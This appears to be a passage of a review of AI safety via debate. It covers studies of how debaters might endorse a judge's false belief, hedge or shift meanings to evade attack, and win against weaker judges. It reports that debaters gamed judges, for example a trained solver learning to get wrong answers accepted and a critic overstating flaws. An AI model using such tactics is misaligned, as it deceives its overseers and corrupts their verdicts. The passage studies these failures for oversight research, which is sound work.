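In the first experiments where a debater argued for its own preferred answer, it could not take the judge into account when choosing that answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and the other must oppose it. The researchers found the preferred answer by asking the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, each question directly. They then took debates they had already run with assigned sides and labelled the copy that had argued for that answer as the protagonist.

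The protagonist is honest by construction because it defends the answer the model gives when there is no judge to persuade. Its answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions with images.

Kenton and colleagues compared these debates with open consultancy. A lone consultant was about as likely to convince the judge when its answer was wrong as when it was right. The judge sided with the protagonist less often when an opponent was present. This made the judge slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. On questions about a hidden text, the judge was still more accurate overall with open consultancy, because the consultant was usually right.

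An opponent can thus make a wrong answer less likely to win, but in open debate the opponent is required to oppose. Kenton and colleagues left for future work a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may choose the same one. If the judge in that version held a strong false belief, both debaters could endorse it, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the judge would hear no objection.

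### How often debate corrects a mistaken person

Whether a debater benefits from endorsing the judge's view depends on how often a debate changes the mind of a judge who starts out wrong. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims from a set of 121 were true. One claim was that home-made cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

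In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for assigned sides over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the judges answered before and after each one.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges gained about equally from debate, going from 64.2% to 71.1% and from 62.0% to 69.0% respectively. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The 15.2-point gap is so large partly because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The 4.7-point gap is not statistically significant.

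The sceptics' initial answers were almost as accurate as those of the mainstream group, so a judge's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they would be wrong about a particular claim. Their confidence was a better guide to whether debate could correct them. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those whose confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33.3% of those above 70. In that last group, the debater defending the wrong answer won two-thirds of the debates, even though its opponent could cite sources for the correct one.

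Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who were wrong more often. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of specific statements on each development, each pair with one true and one false statement. For supersonic aircraft, they first asked people whether humans had managed to build them, and balanced the groups so that about half held the false belief. They then asked a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and lost interest.

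Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements without knowing what the judge believed, and each judge read only one debate. Among the 92 people who answered the same narrow question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

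The reported percentages imply that 54 of the 92 people started with the wrong statement and 19 of them switched to the right one. Of the 38 who started right, four switched to the wrong one. Debate therefore corrected almost five times as many people as it misled, but about two thirds of those who started wrong did not switch. Accuracy among those who held the false belief about the general topic rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though this change was not significant on its own.

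The researchers also tested two of the remedies from 2018 by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three. After the debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Voting improved the average, but in groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the majority vote was right only 41.7% of the time and the weighted vote 44.4%.

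### Model judges

If models judge most debates, as Irving and colleagues expect, then debaters will learn to appeal to the models' starting views. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the results for models are more mixed than the title suggests. The commercial models already answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change just short of significance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Accuracy fell in all three small open-weight models, most sharply in Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

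To study mistaken model judges, the researchers wrote a true or false belief about the general topic into the model's instructions. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. With false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

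A debater arguing for the truth before any of these judges would have lost at least four debates in five. It isn't clear how far this result applies to beliefs that a model acquires in training, because the judges were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They may have kept their answers partly because they were following the first instruction.

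Rahman and colleagues got better results from model judges. They gave copies of GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters could read the judge's profile and 77.3% when they could not. GPT-4o without a profile reached 69.8%.

Letting the debaters know the judge's beliefs did no measurable harm here. But the debaters had assigned sides, so they could use the information only to choose their arguments. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debaters could use similar information to choose their answer, and they often changed their answer.

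### When the consensus answer pays

In training, a debater may face many judges without knowing what each one believes. What matters then is how many of them start out wrong. Let q be the share who start with the false consensus answer, s the chance that a judge who starts right stays right, and c the chance that the debate corrects a judge who starts wrong. The truth wins with probability

(1 − q)s + qc.

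If c is below 0.5 and s is above it, the truth wins at least half the time as long as q is no more than (s − 0.5)/(s − c). The table applies this formula to the rates in the two studies. For Claude Sonnet 4, it pools the judges assigned true beliefs with those assigned false ones.

| Judges | Stayed right (s) | Corrected (c) | Share starting wrong above which the consensus answer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
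| Rahman and colleagues, confidence below 40 | 88% | 62% | Never |
| Rahman and colleagues, confidence 40 to 70 | 80% | 50% | Never (a tie if all start wrong) |
| Rahman and colleagues, confidence above 70 | 87% | 33% | 69% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), people | 89% | 35% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs | 85% | 13% | 49% |

By this estimate, a debater gains by endorsing a false answer only if more than about two thirds of people believe it, even when those people are confident. This is fairly good news for debate. But the estimate assumes that people are as easy to correct on questions that almost everyone gets wrong as on the questions in these studies, and widely shared mistakes may be harder to correct. The debaters also had no training in defending falsehoods. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained the models in their own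 experiments to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

The incentive changes if the debater can tell the judges apart. Suppose 40% of judges are confidently wrong, with the rates in the table's third row. A debater that can't tell which judge it has should give the true answer, which wins about 65% of the time. A debater that recognises the mistaken judges can endorse their mistake and win two thirds of those debates, whereas the true answer would win only one third. Drawing judges at random and hiding their identity from the debaters prevents this. It doesn't help when the same model judges every debate, because the debaters can learn its views from its verdicts. On questions where that judge starts out wrong, a debater wins more often by endorsing the mistake if a debate would correct it less than half the time.

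An opponent can defeat the consensus answer only if the judge can follow the objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

The opposing debater also needs a reason to object. Both studies with human judges assigned one debater to argue for the truth, so the judge always heard the case against a false consensus. A debater free to choose would make that case only if it expected to win at least half the time. It would have won about 60% of debates when judges were unsure of their mistaken view, which would give it reason to object, but only a third when judges were confident, so it would then do better to agree with its opponent.

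## Hedged claims, vague claims and admissions of ignorance

If a debater expects to lose with the answer it believes, it can keep roughly the same answer and make it harder to attack, rather than adopt the judge's view. The hedged answer that won in the worked example is one case. Debaters can make an answer harder to attack in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Linguists have long distinguished vague claims from hedged ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts that George Lakoff argued in 1973 that categories have vague boundaries and that hedges can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Fraser later described hedges as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to a statement. "It's a sort of bird" changes what the speaker is claiming, while "it's probably a bird" changes only how sure the speaker sounds. A speaker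 can also decline to answer.

Suppose a debater is 90% sure that when a floating ice cube melts, the water level stays the same.

| Move | Example | Honest if | Only avoids attack if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the stated confidence | "There's a 60% chance it stays the same" | The debater is 60% sure | It is 90% sure but doubts that the judge will agree |
| Make the claim vague | "It stays much the same in normal conditions" | It knows nothing more exact, or the question is itself vague | It has an exact answer, or changes its meaning when challenged |
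| Say the question can't be settled | "Nobody can tell from this description" | It has no answer it rates well above the others | It has such an answer but expects to lose with it |

A hedge, a vague claim or an admission of ignorance reads the same to the judge whether it is honest or evasive. A debate therefore needs rules under which evasion tends to lose, even though nobody can observe what the debater believes.

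### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters, and others would take too long to debate. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters would answer such questions with misleading claims that nobody could tell from true ones. They would instruct the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it argues successfully that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise a debater could safely answer "I don't know" to every question.

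In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with any confidence. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali, and he would win unless Alice found an advantage of Alaska that the judge couldn't weigh against it.

Debaters can also test a claim of ignorance by acting out the dispute. Suppose they disagree about who would win a long board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long for the debate to resolve. Bob then plays to win quickly while Alice plays to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has shown that the result depends on moves the debate can't reach.

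Irving and colleagues illustrate the rule with two small games. In each, two players called max and min take turns, with max trying to end the game on a high number and min on a low one. A game's value is the number it ends on when both play perfectly. The debate is about whether the value is at most 4, and it allows only two moves, although some lines of play last three.

In one game, min can always answer max's opening move by reaching an ending worth 4 or 2, although the game also has longer lines of play. The debater playing min can therefore prove within two moves that the game's value is at most 4, and a debater who claims ignorance loses.

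In the other game, max can move to a position where min has two choices. Min can end the game at 10, or continue to a position where max moves again and best play leads to 5. The value is 5. If min continues, the debate runs out of moves before reaching a number. If min ends the game, the number is 10, which doesn't help prove that the value is at most 4. The debater who said two moves can't settle the question wins.

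Debaters who can see all of this second game know that its value is 5. But a debater who said "more than 4" couldn't prove it in two moves either, because min would choose the longer line. A successful argument for ignorance therefore shows that the debate can't settle the question, even though the debaters may know the answer. A debater here could honestly say "This debate is too short to settle it" but would be lying if they said "I don't know", and the judge can't tell which statement describes the debater.

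Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nothing is certain. Irving and colleagues concede that they could measure only part of this problem. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate stopped being useful. But if Alice gave a definite answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out, developers might not notice, because her answer would look like any other winning answer.

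Debaters' incentives also depend on the reward for an unsettled debate. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which studies questions without a consensus, has a model judge compare the two sides after three rounds and lets it declare a tie. If a tie were worth half a win, a debater with a 30% chance of winning would gain by making the question look unsettled. Barnes and colleagues list forcing a draw, through delay or confusion, among the dishonest strategies that might defeat their own rules.

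Debaters may not follow the rule even if it is explained to them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, a penalty of 100 makes guessing worthwhile only for a model that is more than 99% sure. The paper attributes this behaviour to training methods that give a model no more credit for abstaining than for being wrong. A debater built on such a model would start out inclined to answer and would have to learn from verdicts when to admit ignorance.

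### A claim that changes its meaning

Vagueness was a practical obstacle in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran. One was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice that remains. In the first sense, a rise in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't rise. In the second sense, the displacement does rise, but this doesn't make the water spill over, because the total displacement hasn't changed. The dishonest debater could say it meant only the ice when the opponent disputed the rise in displacement, and the whole iceberg when the opponent disputed the spill. In this tactic,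 which philosophers call motte and bailey, a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one under attack.

The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but arguments were limited to 250 characters, and "the displacement due to the iceberg" was ambiguous in other ways too. It could mean the volume below the waterline or the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight, and the displaced substance could be water or air. Explaining the switch sometimes worked, but not reliably, and Barnes and colleagues expected much worse problems with concepts less familiar than volume. They also couldn't tell judges to punish every ambiguous statement, because an honest debater working within the same limit makes ambiguous statements too.

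Sometimes the question itself is vague. A reader of their writeup gave the example of whether viruses are alive, where the honest reply is that it depends on what "alive" means. The reader added that such a reply helps less when someone must choose between two actions.

In their 2026 debates about little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues used copies of a model trained to be truthful and made one of each pair defend a false statement. The researchers thought the two debaters might exploit ambiguous wording and drift towards the same position in different words, so they required every argument to fit a broader stance, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This requirement keeps their positions distinct when an experimenter assigns the sides, but it can't be used when debaters choose their own answers.

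### Cross-examining a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues' remedy works because an AI model, unlike a person, can be copied. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a question of up to 200 characters and quote its reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this as a debater erasing its opponent's memory of the debate so far and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

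In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.

- If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater points out that more displacement by the ice doesn't make the water spill over.
- If the copy says it means the ice and the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink.
- If the copy won't say, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasive replies.

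The honest debater can question a copy roughly ten times and choose which replies to show, so inconsistent replies are likely to be caught.

In a counting example from the same work, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because the only prime left is 7. Once a copy of the dishonest debater has chosen a meaning, the honest debater knows which step to attack.

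In theory, letting the honest debater question saved copies of its opponent makes debate much more powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long even to check. Suppose the debate is about the result of a huge computation, and the dishonest debater describes the computer's state at the start, the middle and the end. If a full state is too large for the judge to read, the description of the middle will fit many states. Some follow from the start and some lead to the claimed end, but none does both, so the honest debater can't tell which half to challenge. With saved copies, it can ask for any single digit of any state. The copies don't know what has happened since they were saved, so their usual replies commit the dishonest debater to one exact state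 at every step. Two neighbouring states must then conflict somewhere, and the honest debater can show the judge where.

This argument requires the honest debater to know how the copies will reply. Barnes and colleagues assume it knows this because both debaters are copies of the same model, but one reader objected that two copies could use their computing time on different things. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each debater could see the other's internal activations. That would narrow the gap between what the two debaters know, but it wouldn't help when neither can find the flaw in a long argument.

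Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A debater benefits if its copies agree with one another and its opponent can't predict them, but the opponent is the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. Training on such a game might never converge.

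A copy might also stay evasive, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues respond that the opponent can show this reply to the judge, so the debater can't then rely on the disputed claim. This works well against a debater that needs specific claims to support a specific answer, but less well against one whose answer is so weak that it needs little support.

Cross-examination also can't force a debater to say everything it knows. A copy could reply every time that it meant only the weak version of its claim, and those replies would be consistent and true. To penalise that, the judge has to prefer the more informative answer. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to do this by choosing whoever said "the most useful true thing". Barnes and Christiano later had debaters argue about which of two answers was better, partly because it is often unclear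 whether a single claim counts as true. Under either rule, the stronger answer still loses if the judge doesn't believe it.

### Stating a probability

Stating lower confidence can protect an honest argument from an unfair attack. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, so an argument built from many pieces of weak evidence is easy to defeat. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated its confidence. They warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

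This protection can fail if the judge picks whichever stated probability is closer to the outcome. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and its rival says 99.99%. The judge will prefer the rival whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Likewise, for any claim that is more likely true than false, each debater gains by naming a higher figure than the other, so both end up at 100%, whether the right figure was 51% or 99%.

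Penalizing debaters by how far their stated probability is from the truth has the same fault. A debater that is 90% sure of a claim will be off by 0.1 on average if it says 100%, and by 0.18 if it says 90%.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best by stating the probability it actually believes. A common one is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what turned out to be true. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

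| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | 5.298 |

The honest debater's expected lead is 0.98 × (−0.0201) + 0.02 × 5.298, or about 0.086 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The debater finishes slightly behind its rival in the 98% of cases where the claim is true, and far ahead in the 2% where it is false. Because the rival usually scores better, Barnes and Christiano train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning.

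#### When the verdict stands in for the facts

The calculation above scores both debaters against the facts. In the debates that matter most, nobody knows the facts, so the debaters can only be scored against the judge's verdict.

Suppose a debater is 90% sure that a claim is true but expects the judge to accept it only 40% of the time. If it states a probability x, and the number doesn't itself sway the judge, its expected score is

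0.4 ln x + 0.6 ln(1 − x).

The average score is highest when 0.4/x = 0.6/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.4. Saying 40% scores −0.67 on average and honestly saying 90% scores −1.42, which is 0.75 nats lower. If the score depended on the facts, saying 90% would score 0.55 nats higher than saying 40%. The rule still rewards the debater for reporting its real probability of the scored event, but that event is now the judge accepting the claim.

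A judge who is nearly right can still favour the wrong debater when the claims are close to certain. If the honest debater says 99.9% and its rival says 96%, a judge who is 98% sure of the claim gives the rival the better score. Barnes and Christiano found this problem when they mapped honest arguments about physics. The debaters' largest disagreement on any of the smallest claims was roughly 100% against 96%. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably too much to expect the judge to be at least 99% confident, as was often necessary for the honest debater to score better.

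A debater has to predict the judge well to benefit from underclaiming, and models that haven't been trained to do so don't seem to. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that models overestimated their chances of winning even against copies of themselves, when the chance must be 50%. Such a debater would overstate its chances at first, and scoring its estimates against the judge's verdicts would gradually teach it what the judge accepts.

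### Paying for the margin of victory

Hedging can also help a debater because a debate has only a winner and a loser. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind will start a risky fight that lowers the expected final score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater might likewise look for a subtle argument that has some chance of proving important. This would be useful, but the debater might instead try to mislead the judge.

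*AI safety via debate* suggests that, instead of only picking a winner, the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving the negative of that score. Suppose a debater that is behind can play safe and finish at −0.2, or gamble on a misleading argument that has a 30% chance of finishing at 0.3 and a 70% chance of finishing at −0.8. If only winning counts, the gamble raises its chance of winning from zero to 30%. With graded scores, the gamble lowers its expected score from −0.2 to −0.47.

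The same reasoning makes hedging attractive to a debater that is ahead. Suppose a cautious answer is certain to finish at 0.2, while an exact answer has an 80% chance of finishing at 0.8 and a 20% chance of finishing at −0.3. If only winning counts, the cautious answer is better because it always wins. If scores are graded, the exact answer is better because its expected payoff is 0.58, compared with 0.2 for the cautious one.

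Graded scores need more information from the judge, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to ask for it. One option is to use the judge's confidence, if it tracks the truth. Rahman and colleagues found that confidence tracked the truth better in debate than in consultancy. Among mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%.

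Another option is to ask the judge several times. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems, as Alice, and to criticise the solutions, as Bob. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. Training therefore still rewards a gamble that raises the chance of winning a vote, however badly the gamble goes when it fails.

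### How judges treat hedged answers

Whether hedging helps an answer win depends on how judges react to it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. The judges had a reference answer to compare against. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers when they were stated plainly, but only 47.8% when they included expressions of doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Most models also marked answers down slightly for phrases such as "very confidently". Human judges in the same study based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

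Model judges also preferred confident answers to job interview questions, which have no reference answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models gave confident answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. A debater facing judges like these would learn to sound more certain than it is.

In contrast, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found more hedges in preferred answers than in rejected ones. It examined a widely used set of paired answers to questions about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges. These were mild phrases such as "appears to be" and "suggests", which can make a description sound careful, whereas "I'm not sure" casts doubt on the whole answer. The comparison didn't control for content, so the preferred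 answers may have been better in other ways. If judges do treat the two kinds of hedging differently, a debater could learn to soften its individual claims while avoiding open doubt.

People notice hedges, and some hedges can help them judge answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged moves in a puzzle from the messages that came with them. Hedged messages lowered the player's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100 and made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones, though people also accepted slightly fewer of the correct moves (73.7% against 79.0%). In an exploratory condition where the hedges followed the model's own measured uncertainty, people accepted only 60.1% of correct moves and didn't get the same benefit. A debater that hedged honestly, according to its own uncertainty, could therefore lose support for correct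 answers without helping the judge spot wrong ones.

None of these studies involved a debate, where an opponent can draw attention to a hedge or to a lack of one. Style affects human verdicts in debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Some debaters used jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. Together these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers didn't test hedging. They also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate.

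In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob, one of the debaters trained in the Google DeepMind experiment, pointed out real mistakes but also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Bob's reward rose with every vote against Alice, so it would have lost the debate by admitting that Alice's solution looked right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because users would see only Alice's first answer and Bob's job is to test it as hard as possible. But they call the content of Bob's critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work. They had to cap the length of the critiques to stop Bob from fooling the judge, and the cap may also have kept Bob from making some substantive objections. Alice had to finish each solution with a definite answer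 to a mathematics problem, so it had little opportunity to hedge.

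## Knowledge a debater cannot turn into a convincing argument

A debater sometimes does better to leave out something it knows, because it has no argument for it that the judge would accept. The user then learns less than from a hedged answer, which still gives part of what the debater knows. Some of the omitted knowledge is what Paul Christiano calls inaccessible information, which overseers can neither check nor extract from a model through ordinary training.

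### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano want a method that can draw out anything a model knows. If a model can find the right answer efficiently, training should favour that answer. Their working hypothesis is that knowledge broadly comes either from step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation, or from generalising from data, as when a doctor recognises a rash after seeing hundreds like it.

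Debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning, such as a calculation, where an opponent can dispute one step and the judge can look at it. When a doctor recognises a rash on sight, there are no steps to dispute. The doctor could mention the rash's colour and shape, but a layperson can't tell how much those features prove. The doctor's confidence comes from having seen how earlier cases turned out.

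Barnes and Christiano think much of what a model knows may still be supported by a long argument whose steps a person could each follow. They had hoped debate could verify all such knowledge, but gave up that hope because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. They suggest that when no short or robust argument can justify a decision, people may need grounds for trusting what the model has learned from its data.

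In their 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues avoided questions whose answers debaters could know only from observation. They had tried questions about slinkies, coiled spring toys that behave in surprising ways. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. After that, the team looked for questions that debaters could answer because they understood the problem. The team did not expect or require debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but can't explain it.

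The team also wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. These criteria make the test hard, but they also mean that the failures the team found came from questions where the debaters had an explanation to offer. Debate should do worse when debaters know the answer but can't explain it.

A debater who knows about slinkies could at least show the judge a video, if the rules allowed it. A model that has learned a pattern from millions of examples has no comparable evidence to show, because no single example settles the question and the model may be unable to list the examples it learned from.

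Even a model with perfect records would need a long debate to defend a simple average. Irving and colleagues point out that such a dispute has to proceed by splitting, like the dispute over counting primes. If Alice says that a treatment worked for 70% of a million patients, the debaters have to halve the group about 20 times to get down to one patient's record. At each split, the judge has to understand which patients are in the group, and the debaters have to know the rate within it.

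### What an expert would have to write down

An expert can be rightly 90% sure of an answer and still be unable to make a layperson 90% sure of it. The expert relies on concepts that keep the reasoning short, and a debater has to justify those concepts to the judge or do without them. So even an honest debater may have to present an argument quite different from the reasoning that led to the answer, including every step that the concepts let the expert skip.

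Barnes and Christiano tried writing out the honest arguments for some of their physics questions. Two of the arguments had around 30 claims before they were half written. An argument about three icebergs had more than 20 claims, and only one line of it had reached a claim small enough for a judge to decide. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim in this argument. To avoid that, it would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy of the surrounding air.

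Small doubts about each claim add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument needs all of its 30 claims to be true, and a layperson is 99% sure of each one independently. The layperson should then be about 74% sure of the conclusion, or 55% if there are 60 claims. To reach the expert's 90% with 30 claims, the layperson would have to be about 99.6% sure of each one.

In a debate, the judge can assess one claim instead of the whole list. But the opponent helps choose that claim, and can steer the debate towards the one the judge is least ready to accept.

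### Three obstacles for an unbiased judge

Irving and colleagues raised related problems in 2018, describing three reasons why an honest debater might not win even before a judge with no biases.

Many judgements combine many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows only one. To address this, one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly if the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Suppose two witnesses say, in exactly the same words, that they saw the suspect. Each statement looks convincing alone, but together they may be worth little more than one, because one witness may have copied the other. An opponent who examines either statement by itself will find nothing wrong with it.

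An argument may also fail to convince because it depends on concepts the judge lacks. The judge can still check it if the concepts follow mechanical rules. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics, in which a judge who has never heard of a "free functor" or a "left adjoint" can check that a conclusion about them follows from three premises. But people routinely reason with concepts that nobody can formalise, and no such rules exist for checking an editor's view that the ending of a novel feels unearned.

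The judge may also distrust the method of reasoning. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. A judge who has never seen this kind of calculation may side with a debater who says 99%. The honest debater has to teach the judge the method within the length of a debate. Irving and colleagues expect that more advanced arguments might depend on methods that no person yet understands, and that convincing a judge that those methods are sound might be impossible.

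Their complexity theorem suggests that a sophisticated enough judge could overcome these obstacles under simple conditions. They doubt that this carries over to AI systems whose reasoning is powerful but informal.

### What the digit players could not show

The 2018 digit experiment was an early measurement of how often a debater knows the answer but can't convince the judge. The honest player knew the correct digit, yet it lost on 11.1% of images when the players revealed six pixels and on 14.8% when they revealed four. Both players searched 10,000 simulated continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so poor play probably explains few of these losses.

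The strict scoring explains some of the losses, since the honest player lost an image if a single lie succeeded. The rule that kept the honest player from revealing blank spots also contributed. A debater would be similarly restricted if it could only quote from a document and the right answer depended on something the document never mentions.

Showing the judge six pixels instead of four raised the honest player's win rate only slightly, from 85.2% to 88.9%, while the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels rose from 48.2% to 59.4%.

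### Training against a weaker judge

In the digit game, the players had fixed evidence and did no learning. An experiment Google DeepMind published in August 2026 tested what debaters learn from a judge's verdicts. Alice solved mathematics problems and Bob criticised the solutions. Kenton and colleagues chose competition-style problems because a program can check the final answers, which let them compare the verdicts with the truth.

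The same model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The debater model started slightly below this level and soon passed it. Alice and Bob reasoned privately before they wrote, and the judge saw only what they wrote. It decided whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of what it thought of the reasoning.

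The team compared three kinds of training. In the first, the judge read Alice's solution with no critic. In the second, it also read Bob's critique. In the third, a program replaced the judge and rewarded Alice for correct answers, which gave a rough upper limit on how well training on a judge's verdicts could work.

To track how reliable the judge was, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

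(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A judge that accepts almost everything can match a more selective judge on simple accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. One judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, while another accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Both are 75% accurate, but the first scores 0.19 and the second 0.38.

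Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable. Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined because Alice was learning to get wrong answers accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up.

| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Declines |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Holds |
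| True labels | 77.3% | Levels off |

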